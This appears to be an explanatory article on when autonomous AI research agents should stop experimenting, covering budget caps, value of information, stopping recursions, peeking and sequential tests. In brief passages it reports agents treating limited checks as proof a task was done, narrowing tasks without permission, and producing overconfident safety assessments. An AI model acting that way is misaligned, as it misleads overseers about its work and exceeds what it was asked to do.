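# When an autonomous research agent should stop experimenting and conclude

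## The decision to stop experimenting

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them and interprets the results with little or no human help. Most current ones are language models that use software tools in a loop. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls this type an "agentic scientific system", which may generate ideas, search the literature, write and run code, analyse the results and draft the report, without necessarily acting in the physical world.

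After each result, an autonomous research agent can run another experiment, give up on the idea, or write up what it has. A human scientist makes the same choice, usually guided by a supervisor, a deadline and some fear of embarrassment. An agent may make it dozens of times overnight, often with nobody checking its work until the report arrives.

### The loop

The model at the centre of the agent only takes in text and produces text, and it has no memory between calls. It can request a tool, but as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, other software must carry out the request. That software is the harness, which many developers also call a scaffold. It runs the tools, feeds the results back to the model, keeps the records, and can end or extend the run.

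Tools are whatever the harness can operate for the model, such as a code interpreter, a web search or a queue of training jobs. The budget is the total the run may use, whether measured in tool calls, tokens (the pieces of text providers count to measure a model's use), computing time, money or days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for graphics processors and access to the open web, and asked it to answer the central question of an unpublished paper.

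The trajectory is the full record of what the model wrote, what it did and what came back during one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A research agent's conclusion can also differ from the outcome, and this is harder to check because no database holds the true effect of a training change.

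*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a simple version of the loop. The agent reads its research log, picks one hypothesis, writes down the motivation and the exact change, submits one training job and ends its turn. When the job finishes, the agent compares the result with the best design so far and either keeps the change or discards it. This rule is convenient, but it pushes the search towards greedy hill-climbing, in which the agent keeps only changes that bring an immediate improvement. The agent also judges each hypothesis by a single comparison, which is unreliable if the measurements are noisy.

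Either the model or the harness can end a run. In its fully autonomous mode, the system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) continues until its planning component proposes no next step or it reaches a limit, 20 iterations by default. A harness can also prevent a run from ending. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an agent tried to finish on a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline, and an outer loop blocked it and made it do more work first.

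A model can end its turn without concluding anything. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run that lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The model produced a hypothesis and a way to falsify it but wrote no experiment code before announcing that it was stopping and ready for its next instruction.

### What "stopping" covers

People use "stop" for three different decisions. An agent can drop one hypothesis and continue with others, stop collecting data altogether, or tell others what it concludes from the data.

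Dropping a hypothesis may be the hardest of these decisions to undo, though it looks like the smallest, because the agent may never return to the idea. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) treats dropping a hypothesis as a distinct research skill. One of its tasks gives the agent tuning logs from an unproductive direction and checks whether the agent recommends giving up.

Mathematicians separate the decision of when to stop from the decision of what to conclude. *Sequential analysis*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes a statistical decision problem as having a termination rule, which determines when observation ends, and a set of terminal decisions, from which the statistician then chooses. Classical methods fix the stopping time in advance, while sequential methods let it depend on the observations so far. An agent can make one decision well and the other badly. It might stop at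 a sensible point but overstate the result, or stop much too soon but admit how little it knows. The second agent does less harm because its reader knows to run more experiments.

That admission is an inconclusive verdict, a final report that the evidence does not settle the question and what is missing. King holds that a system should not force every experiment into support or rejection, and should identify the extra measurement, replication or precision that would resolve the doubt. He adds that a negative result is meaningful only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the predicted effect. Finding that a change has no effect is therefore different from being unable to tell, but an agent in a hurry can easily report the first when its evidence supports only the second.

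### A running example

Suppose an agent is testing a change to how a model is trained. In each paired run, it trains the model once with the change and once without, keeping everything else as equal as it can, and records the difference in test accuracy. Chance makes this difference vary from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Assume that the paired runs are independent and the noise is normally distributed. Real effects can be any size, but to keep the arithmetic short, assume the true effect is either 0 or +1 point, each with probability 0.5 before any data.

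A single pair is weak evidence. Even if the change does nothing, about 31% of pairs will show a gain of a point or more. Averaging more pairs reduces the noise, but slowly. The standard error of the average after *n* pairs is 2/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

Bayes' rule turns the results into a probability. A pair with difference *x* multiplies the odds that the effect is real by exp((*x* − 0.5)/4), the ratio of the two normal curves at *x*. The starting odds are 1 to 1, so after *n* pairs with average *m* the odds are

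exp(*n*(*m* − 0.5)/4) to 1.

For 16 pairs, with a standard error of half a point, this gives:

| Average difference over 16 pairs | Probability that the effect is real |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 12% |
| 0.5 points | 50% |
| 0.85 points | 80% |
| 1 point | 88% |
| 1.5 points | 98% |

In the second row, the agent sees an average of 0.5 after 32 training runs and is exactly as uncertain as it was before them. This result is not unusual. If the effect is real, an average near 0.5 is just as likely as one near 1.5, since each is one standard error from the true value.

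### Two errors, and why one cap cannot cure both

An agent concludes prematurely when it ends an inquiry or drops a hypothesis on evidence too weak to settle it, even though it could afford to collect more. An agent that declares success after seeing +1.5 on its first pair makes this mistake, because that pair raises the probability only from 50% to 56%. But an agent that runs out of money at 56% and reports that probability has made no mistake, because it could not afford more evidence.

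Overexploration is continuing to gather evidence after it has stopped being worthwhile. The agent at 98% that orders another fifty pairs is probably doing this, although the answer depends on the value of information, which is how much one more result is expected to improve the final decision. The waste can be large. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), an automated search for strategies had a fixed budget of 103 trials. A rule that compared the best candidate so far with a threshold set by the search's early trials stopped the search after 8 or 9 trials. The strategies it chose performed about as well on held-out data as those from the full search, with overlapping confidence intervals, and spending on model calls fell from about $1.80 to about $0.10.

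The usual control is a budget cap, which can only shorten a run and doesn't depend on what the run has found. If the cap in the running example is 16 pairs, the agent whose average sits at 0.5 must stop with its question unanswered. Another agent, whose first 8 pairs average 2 points, reaches 95% halfway through but can still run the other 8. Moving the cap helps one of these agents at the expense of the other.

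Raising an agent's budget does little if the agent stops before using it up. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, raised a web-search agent's allowance from 30 uses of each tool to 100, and its average number of searches rose only from 13.77 to 14.24. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, put agents in a synthetic laboratory where they had to work out a hidden causal mechanism with a limited number of interventions. Successful and failed runs alike left about half the interventions unused, and the failed runs mostly ended on hypotheses that mispredicted data the agent had already collected. On *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated laboratories, only 40% of failing runs had used up their budget.

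Removing the time limit does not solve the problem either. The agents in *Into the Unknown* (2026) worked on open scientific problems with no deadline, substantial computing power and up to five retries, yet every submission was incomplete or below the standard the scientists had set. Some of this is surely due to lack of ability. But the researchers also read 64 of the 105 submissions and found agents treating limited checks as proof that the whole task was done, and narrowing the task without permission.

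Other agents make the opposite mistake and continue with tasks they will not complete. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs, replayed them turn by turn, and at each turn asked the same model either to estimate the remaining cost or to declare the task impossible. On runs that would fail, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used, and declared it impossible only in the last fifth. Stopping when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The figures may not carry over to research, because the tasks were puzzles, searches, software repairs and warehouse planning. Still, they show that a run can contain a usable signal to stop long before it reaches its budget cap.

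Telling the agent about its cap does not fully solve the problem, since smaller models in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) answered at whatever deadline they had. The agent also needs evidence-driven stopping, where the stopping point changes with the evidence and not only with the step count or deadline.

### Good reasons to stop

King lists six grounds on which a research programme may stop, and each has a counterpart in the running example.

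- The data have distinguished the competing hypotheses well enough. The agent has reached 98%, say, and its user needed 95%. Sequential tests, which allow for checking the data as they arrive, make this ground precise.
- Further experiments have low expected information value. The next few pairs could hardly change what anyone does.
- The project has met its practical objective. Some other change has already brought the model to its target accuracy.
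- Risk or resource use exceeds the expected benefit. A gain of one point may not justify another week of a shared cluster.
- The results show that the problem needs a different representation. If the differences cluster around −3 and +5, "0 or +1" was the wrong pair of hypotheses, and more pairs will not repair it.
- Someone independent should replicate the result before the work goes further, for instance because the agent wrote its own evaluation code.

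Only the first of these requires the agent to have its answer. If the agent stops for one of the others while the question is still open, and can report only "it works" or "it does not", it will have to misreport. King warns against deciding on statistical certainty alone, because scientific significance, cost, safety and other uses of the same resources also matter. His list does not include a deadline or a draft that looks finished.

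### Calibration and epistemic humility

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. In the running example, 16 pairs averaging 0.85 points justify 80% confidence because, across many projects with this result, about four in five changes would be real.

An agent with those 16 pairs would overstate the evidence by reporting, without qualification, that "the change improves accuracy", and would understate it by reporting that "the results are too noisy to say anything", which discards useful evidence. Epistemic humility, as a measurable disposition, means claiming neither more nor less than the evidence supports. This differs from the everyday sense of humility, in which a person can hardly be too modest. Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how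 it wants its model Claude to behave. It asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, and describes giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice".

Calibration alone does not make an agent stop at the right time. An agent that always quit after a single pair and reported the correct probability, usually near 50%, would be perfectly calibrated and almost useless.

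### Who pays for a wrong conclusion

When an agent stops experimenting at the wrong point, the consequences fall mostly on other people. A team that adopts a useless training change wastes computing time, and a team that discards a useful one may never learn what it lost. The stakes are higher when the research concerns AI safety. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that agents doing such research could produce convincing but overconfident safety assessments without any intent to sabotage. Developers might then deploy a misaligned system before anyone caught the error. The paper describes a possible future and gives no actual case of such a deployment. If its argument is right, though, some of the harm would fall on members of the public who had no say in when the experiments stopped.

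## Stopping when another experiment is worth less than it costs

King gives the low expected information value of further experiments as one ground for stopping. In decision theory, an experiment has value when its result might change what someone does, and an agent should stop when that expected benefit is less than the experiment's cost. This value of information is easy to calculate for a single experiment, but much harder when the agent can run others afterward.

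### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, presents Good's proof and traces earlier work that anticipated it.

Suppose an agent must choose one act *a* and is unsure which of several hypotheses *H*ᵢ is true. Write *u*(*a*, *H*ᵢ) for the payoff of the act if that hypothesis holds. If the agent decides now, the best it can expect is

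*D* = maxₐ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) *u*(*a*, *H*ᵢ).

Now let it run an experiment with possible results *E*ₖ. After each result it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks whichever act then looks best. The value of the experiment, before subtracting its cost, is

VOI = Σₖ P(*E*ₖ) maxₐ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ | *E*ₖ) *u*(*a*, *H*ᵢ) − *D*.

This value can't be negative, because the agent could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, which earns *D* on average. Choosing the best act for each result does at least as well. An experiment has no value for the decision at hand when the same act would be best after every possible result, even if the results would be informative.

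Others saw this before Good. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, which Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931, and L. J. Savage gave his own proof in 1954. Good acknowledged Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, whose *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) discusses the value of sampling information. Once calculated, that value is also the most one should spend on the sample. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* draw this use from the same theorem.

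The theorem holds only if the evidence is free and collecting it does not alter the facts on which the decision depends. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". The agent also needs definite probabilities, since *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, does extend it to evidence that is itself uncertain, provided the agent updates by a suitable generalisation of Bayes' rule. For a language model, the assumption about updating is the doubtful one, as some of the measurements below show.

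### What one more pair is worth

The running example needs payoffs before any of this applies to it. Say that adopting a real improvement is worth +100, adopting a useless change costs 100, and declining is worth 0. At probability *p* that the effect is real, adopting is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), so

*D*(*p*) = max(0, 200*p* − 100).

At 50% this is 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer adopting to declining. Suppose it runs one pair and adopts if the difference is above 0.5 points, the level at which the odds turn in favour of a real effect. A real improvement passes that mark 59.9% of the time and a useless change 40.1%. The expected payoff is

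0.5 × 0.599 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.401 × 100 ≈ 9.9.

One pair is therefore worth about 9.9, even though it will usually leave the agent's confidence between 40% and 60%. The agent was nearly indifferent between its options, so a small change in confidence was enough to change its choice.

At 90% the agent already intends to adopt, and *D* is 80. Only a result that brings the probability below 50% can change its mind. Its odds are 9 to 1, so the pair would have to multiply them by less than 1/9, which takes a difference below −8.3 points. A useless change produces such a result about 17 times in a million, and a real improvement about 1.7 times in a million. Declining a useless change saves 100 and declining a real one forgoes 100, so the pair is worth

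100 × (0.1 × 0.000017 − 0.9 × 0.0000017) ≈ 0.00002.

A block of 25 pairs is a different matter. The standard error of its average is 0.4 points, and an average below 0.15 is now enough to bring the probability under 50%. That happens 64.5% of the time if the change is useless and 1.7% of the time if it is real. The block is worth

100 × (0.1 × 0.645 − 0.9 × 0.0166) ≈ 5.

Learning the truth for certain would be worth 10 at this point, because there is a 10% chance that it would save the agent from losing 100. Twenty-five pairs are worth about half that, and one pair is worth almost nothing.

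| Probability that the effect is real | Value of deciding now | Added by one pair | Added by 25 pairs | Per pair in the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 9.9 | 39.4 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 40 | 0.4 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 60 | 0.02 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 80 | 0.00002 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 98% | 96 | effectively 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

An agent using one-step lookahead compares the value of one more pair with its cost and stops when the cost is higher. This rule can stop the agent too early because it ignores how evidence accumulates. At 90%, no single pair can overturn the decision, so the agent stops at practically any cost per pair. But many pairs together might well overturn it, and the block of 25 is worth running whenever a pair costs less than about 0.2. An agent that asks itself "would one more run change my mind?" is using this rule, and near 90% it will nearly always answer no.

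The table also applies to the agent from the previous section, which was at 98% and ordered another fifty pairs. Those fifty would add about 1.3 in total, or 0.026 each. The order is worth placing only if a pair costs less than that.

### The stopping recursion

Committing to a block in advance is wasteful too, because the first few results may make the rest unnecessary. The full solution lets the agent reconsider after every pair. Let *c* be the cost of a pair, *p*′ the probability after seeing its result, and *V*ₙ(*p*) the value of being at probability *p* after *n* pairs and acting as well as possible from then on. Then

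*V*ₙ(*p*) = max{ *D*(*p*), −*c* + E[*V*ₙ₊₁(*p*′)] }.

If the budget allows at most *N* pairs, then *V*ₙ(*p*) = *D*(*p*) at *n* = *N*, because the agent has to decide. Working backwards from there gives the value with one pair left, then two, and so on. The agent stops when *D*(*p*), the value of deciding now, is at least the expected value of going on. One-step lookahead uses the same formula but replaces *V*ₙ₊₁ on the right with *D*, as if the next pair had to be the last.

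The difference is large in the running example. Suppose the agent is 90% sure the change is real and a pair costs 0.5. Under one-step lookahead, the agent stops. It should also refuse a block of 25 pairs, which would cost 12.5 to gain 5. But it can run pairs one at a time, adopting the change once the probability is back at 90% or above and declining it once the probability falls to 10% or below. Usually the change is real and the run ends quickly. On average, this plan takes about 3.8 pairs, costing 1.9, and gains about 2.8, so the agent should continue. Continuing remains right up to a cost of roughly 0.7 per pair, more than three times the limit implied by the fixed block.

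So an agent has more reason to continue when it is free to stop early. The right stopping point therefore depends on how the agent will behave later. An agent that will ignore the next pair's results, or won't have the resources to run more pairs afterward, has less reason to run that pair.

### Paying for information instead of decisions

Often nobody can say what the result will be used for. Lindley addressed this case in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), where the aim of experimenting is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His measure uses Shannon's entropy, *H*, which is a number for how uncertain a probability distribution is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. The expected information gain of an experiment *x* is the average drop in entropy about the unknown quantity θ once its result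 *y* is in:

EIG(*x*) = *H*[p(θ)] − E_y *H*[p(θ | *y*, *x*)].

*On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) reports that statisticians widely adopted the measure for choosing prior distributions and models as well as experiments.

Information gain can be a poor guide to decision value. In the running example, going from 50% to 90% reduces the information from one pair by a factor of less than three, from about 0.044 bits to about 0.016, but reduces the decision value from 9.9 to 0.00002. An agent that counts bits will therefore have some reason to continue at 90%, while one-step lookahead on payoffs gives none. Counting bits is an advantage if more pairs are coming. But someone still has to decide how much computing time 0.016 bits is worth, and an agent rewarded for bits alone will keep refining estimates that nobody needs.

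### Learning what to test and when to stop

A research agent's choice of experiments and its decision about when to stop affect each other. The agent has good reason to stop if its next experiments would be badly designed, but if it always stops early, it never learns how to design later ones. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2026) treats choosing experiments and deciding when to stop as one problem.

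Most earlier work fixed the number of experiments beforehand or stopped when some statistic crossed a threshold. An exception is the "terminator" that Donald Berry and colleagues built for drug trials in 2002, which was used to decide whether to abandon a drug, keep looking for the right dose or move to a confirmatory trial. Cheng and Huan, who wanted a more general method, define the reward as the information gained since the start minus the cost of the experiments. They prove that, for any fixed way of choosing experiments, the recursion gives the best stopping rule.

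Solving the recursion exactly takes too much computation when experiments can vary continuously, so the method trains two neural networks on simulated campaigns. One network takes the history and proposes the next experiment. The other estimates the value of running that experiment and acting well afterwards. The agent stops when the reward it could collect now is at least that estimate. Neither network has to learn a separate "stop" action, which seems to matter because a general-purpose reinforcement learning method that did have to learn one did not reliably find the right stopping behaviour on a problem where experiments were free and the right answer was to use them all.

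Early in training, the system's designs are poor, so later experiments look worthless and it stops. It then never runs a good later experiment, so its estimate of their value stays low. Cheng and Huan avoid this by overriding most of the stop decisions at the start of training and phasing out the overrides, an approach they call a curriculum.

They tested the method on three simulated problems. In the simplest, the system measures an unknown number through Gaussian noise, and the exact answer is available for comparison:

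| Cost of an experiment | Reward after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.203 | 2.547 | 2.749 | 2.892 |
| 0.25 | 1.953 | 2.047 | 1.999 | 1.892 |
| 0.5 | 1.703 | 1.547 | 1.249 | 0.892 |

As the cost of an experiment rises, the best stopping point moves from the last permitted experiment to the second and then the first, and the trained system came close to this in the settings tested. In this problem, the amount learned from each measurement doesn't depend on its result, so a fixed number of experiments is optimal at any given cost, and a budget cap set at that number would be optimal too. The running example is different because the agent is choosing between two hypotheses, and a lucky sequence of results can settle the question early.

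In a second problem, with a nonlinear measurement and a cost of 0.5, the system learned to stop after about one experiment. A threshold rule stopped after about two and earned less.

The early-stopping trap was clearest in the third problem, where a moving sensor searches for the source of a contaminant and each move limits where it can go next. At a cost of 0.5 per measurement, the ordinarily trained system stopped after about 2.4 measurements on average. The system trained with the curriculum took slightly more than 3 and earned a substantially higher reward. In one example with the same source and starting point, the ordinarily trained system stopped after two measurements with a total reward of −0.564, while the curriculum-trained system took three and earned 2.198. The extra measurement explains only part of that difference, because the two systems had already moved the sensor differently.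 At a cost of 0.8, the two systems still stopped at different times but earned about the same reward.

These problems are small, with at most five experiments and a simulator that gives the correct probability of every result. A research agent testing ideas about model training has no such simulator. But the trap probably extends beyond these problems, because any agent that learns from its own runs gets no evidence about the experiments it never reached.

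### Estimating information with a language model

To calculate information gain, an agent needs a list of hypotheses and the probability of each result under each hypothesis. For an open-ended question, nobody has written these down. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gets them from a language model. Its main test is the game of 20 Questions, in which each question is an experiment and the unknown is the hidden animal, celebrity or thing.

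At each turn the method, which they also call BED-LLM, asks the model for a varied batch of hypotheses and discards those that conflict with the answers so far. It gives the remaining ones equal probability. The model then proposes candidate questions, and for each question and hypothesis the method reads off the probability the model gives to "yes" and "no". It scores each question by

EIG = *H*[average prediction] − average of *H*[prediction under each hypothesis],

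which equals Lindley's quantity with the roles of the result and the unknown exchanged. The second term matters a good deal. In the paper's illustration, a question about whether a celebrity is European has a total uncertainty of 0.97 bits and only 0.17 once the person is known, so it scores 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a total uncertainty of 0.89, but 0.88 remains even when the person is known, and the score is 0.01. A research agent makes the second kind of mistake when it picks an experiment because its outcome is hard to predict, and the outcome turns out to be hard to predict because it is mostly noise.

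Across six models and three categories, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for a good question. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 45% to 93% on animals, from 45% to 86% on celebrities and from 34% to 64% on things. When GPT-4o used its own judgement instead of the calculation to choose the most informative question from the same kind of candidates, it reached only 70% on animals.

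Choudhury and colleagues' most relevant finding for stopping is that the models were heavily overconfident in a few hypotheses and often proposed ones that earlier answers had already ruled out. Both problems got worse as the game went on. Without the filtering step, GPT-4o's success on animals fell to 25%, below plain prompting. Good's theorem assumes that an agent updates correctly on its evidence, which these models did not do. An agent that handles evidence this badly can't count on more of it to improve its decisions, even when the evidence is free.

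BED-LLM has no rule for when an agent should stop. It ranks possible questions, and each game allows 20. When only one hypothesis is left on the list, the method guesses it, and if the guess is wrong, it continues with one question fewer. That works in a game where a wrong guess uses up one turn, but it would be a dangerous rule for ending research, because the list can shrink to one hypothesis when the model can't generate more.

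The calculation is also slow. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask informative questions directly. Amortising means doing the computation once, during training, instead of at every turn. The method, ASIG, rewards each question for its estimated information gain, adds 5 for a correct guess, and subtracts 1 for every question or guess that does not end the game. This penalty, which BED-LLM lacks, gives the trained model a reason to finish. In early experiments the model rarely guessed at all, so the researchers had to train it without the information reward first. Later work builds on similar rewards to train agents to recognise when they know enough.

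ASIG more than doubled the success rate at 20 Questions on a 7-billion-parameter model, but on a 14-billion-parameter model it added only 4.2 percentage points for animals and 1.8 for plants. It beat the researchers' own reimplementation of BED-LLM in two of the four comparisons, and BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long per game.

Hartmann and colleagues then tried the models on MediQ, a medical benchmark in which the model decides at each turn whether to answer or to ask the patient something else. This comes closer to a test of stopping. They counted wrong answers the model had chosen to commit to, and cases in which it went on asking although it already knew enough:

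| Model | Wrong after choosing to answer | Kept asking with enough information |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, before training | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| 7 billion, after ASIG | 33.4% | 11.7% |
| 14 billion, before training | 20.7% | 16.5% |
| 14 billion, after ASIG | 22.2% | 16.4% |

The smaller model became slightly more careful and the larger one slightly less. Changes this small give little reason to think that learning to ask good questions also teaches a model when to stop. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well produce better lists and have better judgement. The method would still leave a gap between ranking experiments and deciding to end them.

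### Where the method breaks

The calculation only considers hypotheses on the agent's list. Suppose the true effect in the running example is 0.4 points, but the agent still allows only 0 or +1. After 400 pairs with an average of 0.4, its odds of +1 against 0 are exp(400 × (0.4 − 0.5)/4), or about 22,000 to 1 in favour of no effect. Another pair then has no value, so under the recursion the agent stops. But the standard error is now 0.1, so the average is four standard errors from the answer the agent is about to report. Bayes' rule favours 0 because 0.4 is closer to 0 than to 1. The agent needed a separate check on whether either hypothesis fitted the data, which the recursion doesn't include. Agents made this mistake in most of the failed runs in *CausaLab*. Adding "something else" to the list is of limited help, because the agent can't calculate how likely a result is under a hypothesis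 it hasn't described.

The payoffs are another weak point, because the ±100 in the example was invented and the answer is very sensitive to it. If adopting a useless change loses 900 instead of 100, an agent at 90% has no reason to prefer adopting the change over rejecting it, and one more pair is worth 17.8 instead of 0.00002 on the same evidence. For a change to a training recipe, a team could probably estimate the payoffs to within a factor of a few. For a finding about whether a model is safe to deploy, reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of nine, and the agent would be choosing a number for people it will never hear from. The cost of an experiment can also be hard to state. A night on an idle cluster may cost almost nothing, while the same night before a deadline delays somebody else's work.

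Finally, estimating the value of an experiment takes computation, which also uses time. *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, treats each computation as an action that is worth taking if it is likely to improve the agent's choice by more than the time is worth. Applied strictly, this leads to a regress, since working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. Russell and Wefald avoid the regress by looking only one step ahead. This repeats the error from the running example, because it can reject computations that are worth doing together but not alone.

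How much this matters depends on how much time and compute the experiments take. A question in 20 Questions takes very little of either, so a method that makes the game 25 times slower is hard to justify for many uses. But if a pair of training runs would occupy a cluster for a day, an agent can spend several minutes estimating whether they are worth running without adding much to the total. Cheng and Huan's system does nearly all of its computation during training, so each later decision needs only an update of the probabilities and a quick pass through each network. However, it works only on the kind of problem it was trained on, and a research agent often faces problems it hasn't seen before.

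## Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An agent can rarely quantify what a right or wrong conclusion is worth, but it can set a standard of evidence in advance and stop once the results meet it. This is the first of King's six grounds for stopping. However, an agent that checks its results repeatedly will sometimes meet the standard by chance, and the risk grows with each check.

### Peeking

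The ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. The agent decides how many pairs to run, runs them all, and then calculates how often chance alone would produce an average at least as far from zero as the one it observed. This frequency is the p-value, and most fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. With 16 pairs in the running example, the average must be at least 0.98 points from zero (1.96 standard errors) to be significant, which happens 5% of the time when the change has no effect.

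Peeking means repeating the test as results arrive and stopping when it looks significant. If an agent tests a useless change after every pair, the chance that it has seen at least one significant result grows:

| Pairs run, with a test after each | Chance of a false finding so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of finding a significant effect in a change that does nothing keeps rising towards 100% as the agent adds pairs and rechecks the result. The average settles towards zero, but its standard error also shrinks, and the ratio of the two keeps fluctuating. The law of the iterated logarithm shows that the peaks of this ratio grow without limit, though extremely slowly, so with enough computing time the ratio will pass 1.96 or any other fixed threshold.

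Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, used poker results to measure the problem. They took the winnings of language-model agents over 71,439 hands and shifted them so that the true advantage was zero. They then drew 2,000 simulated leaderboard entries of 5,000 hands each from this pool. A monitor checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the 30th onward and stopped the first time the interval excluded zero. This produced a false claim of an advantage or disadvantage in 1,227 entries, or 61%. Half of those claims came by hand 59, when a short run of luck can still move the average a long way.

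People have always peeked at results, but the time it took used to limit them. Meta runs an agent that helps its staff with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) point out that another comparison now takes seconds, when it once took an analyst hours. They audit finished sessions for, among other things, proposals to extend an experiment after somebody has seen its results.

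### Wald's test

Looking after every pair does no harm if the test allows for it. Abraham Wald published such a test in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test, which he had developed for quality control in manufacturing. It keeps a running total of evidence. In the running example, a pair with difference *x* adds

(*x* − 0.5)/4,

the logarithm of how much more probable that difference is if the effect is +1 than if it is 0. A difference of 2.5 points adds 0.5, a difference of 0.5 adds nothing, and a difference of −1.5 takes 0.5 away. For an agent that began at 50%, the total is the logarithm of its current odds.

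Suppose the agent accepts a 5% chance of adopting a useless change and a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. It keeps experimenting until the total reaches either an upper or a lower line. The total should reach the upper line first 80% of the time if the improvement is real and 5% of the time if the change is useless, so that result should be 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable with a real improvement. The logarithm of 16 is 2.77, so the agent adopts the change when the total reaches +2.77. For the lower line, the ratio is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, with a logarithm of −1.56, so the agent drops the change when the total reaches −1.56. If the change was equally likely to be real or useless at the start, the probability that it is a real improvement is about 94% at the upper line and about 17% at the lower line.

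The average length of a run is the average final total divided by the average change per pair. If the effect is real, the total rises by 0.125 per pair on average. It ends at +2.77 in 80% of runs and at −1.56 in the other 20%, which averages 1.91, so a run takes about 15 pairs (1.91/0.125). If the change is useless, the total falls by 0.125 per pair on average and ends at an average of −1.34, so a run takes about 11 pairs. A fixed-sample test for a gain with the same error rates always needs 25 pairs.

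These averages are slightly too low, because the total rarely lands exactly on a line and usually jumps past it. A standard correction for this overshoot raises them to about 19 and 13 pairs. The extra evidence also lowers the error rates to about 4% and 15%, and a fixed-sample test would need 31 pairs to match those rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

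This works for both agents, which a single budget cap could not do. The agent whose first 8 pairs averaged 2 points has a total of 3.0, which is already above the upper line, so it can stop without running the other 8. The agent whose average is 0.5 after 16 pairs has a total of exactly zero, so it should run more pairs if its budget allows.

The stopping recursion also gives two lines of this kind for these two hypotheses if every pair costs the same and the budget has no cap. The recursion's lines come from payoffs and costs, while Wald's come from tolerable error rates, which people often find easier to agree on. Wald's test has the same weakness as the recursion, though, and about 73% of the time it would drop a change with a true effect of 0.4 points.

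### E-values

Wald's calculation assumes that the agent stops at one of the two lines. In practice, an agent may stop because its money runs out or its user asks for an answer, and somebody may restart the experiment a week later. E-values limit the rate of false findings in all these cases.

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis whose expected value is at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In the running example, exp((*x* − 0.5)/4) is an e-value for a single pair because its expected value is exactly 1 when the change is useless. If the gambler starts with one dollar and bets everything on each pair, the amount they have after *n* pairs, in dollars, is the product of the *n* e-values.

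No rule for when to leave a fair game makes it profitable on average. Suppose the gambler starts with one dollar, plans to leave on reaching 20 dollars, and gets there with probability *r*. The gambler then leaves with at least 20*r* dollars on average. That average can't exceed the one dollar staked, so *r* is at most 1/20. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general version in 1939. If a change is useless, the chance that the product of the e-values ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often and however long the agent checks. The agent can stop for any reason, and a second team can continue by multiplying in e-values from its own pairs.

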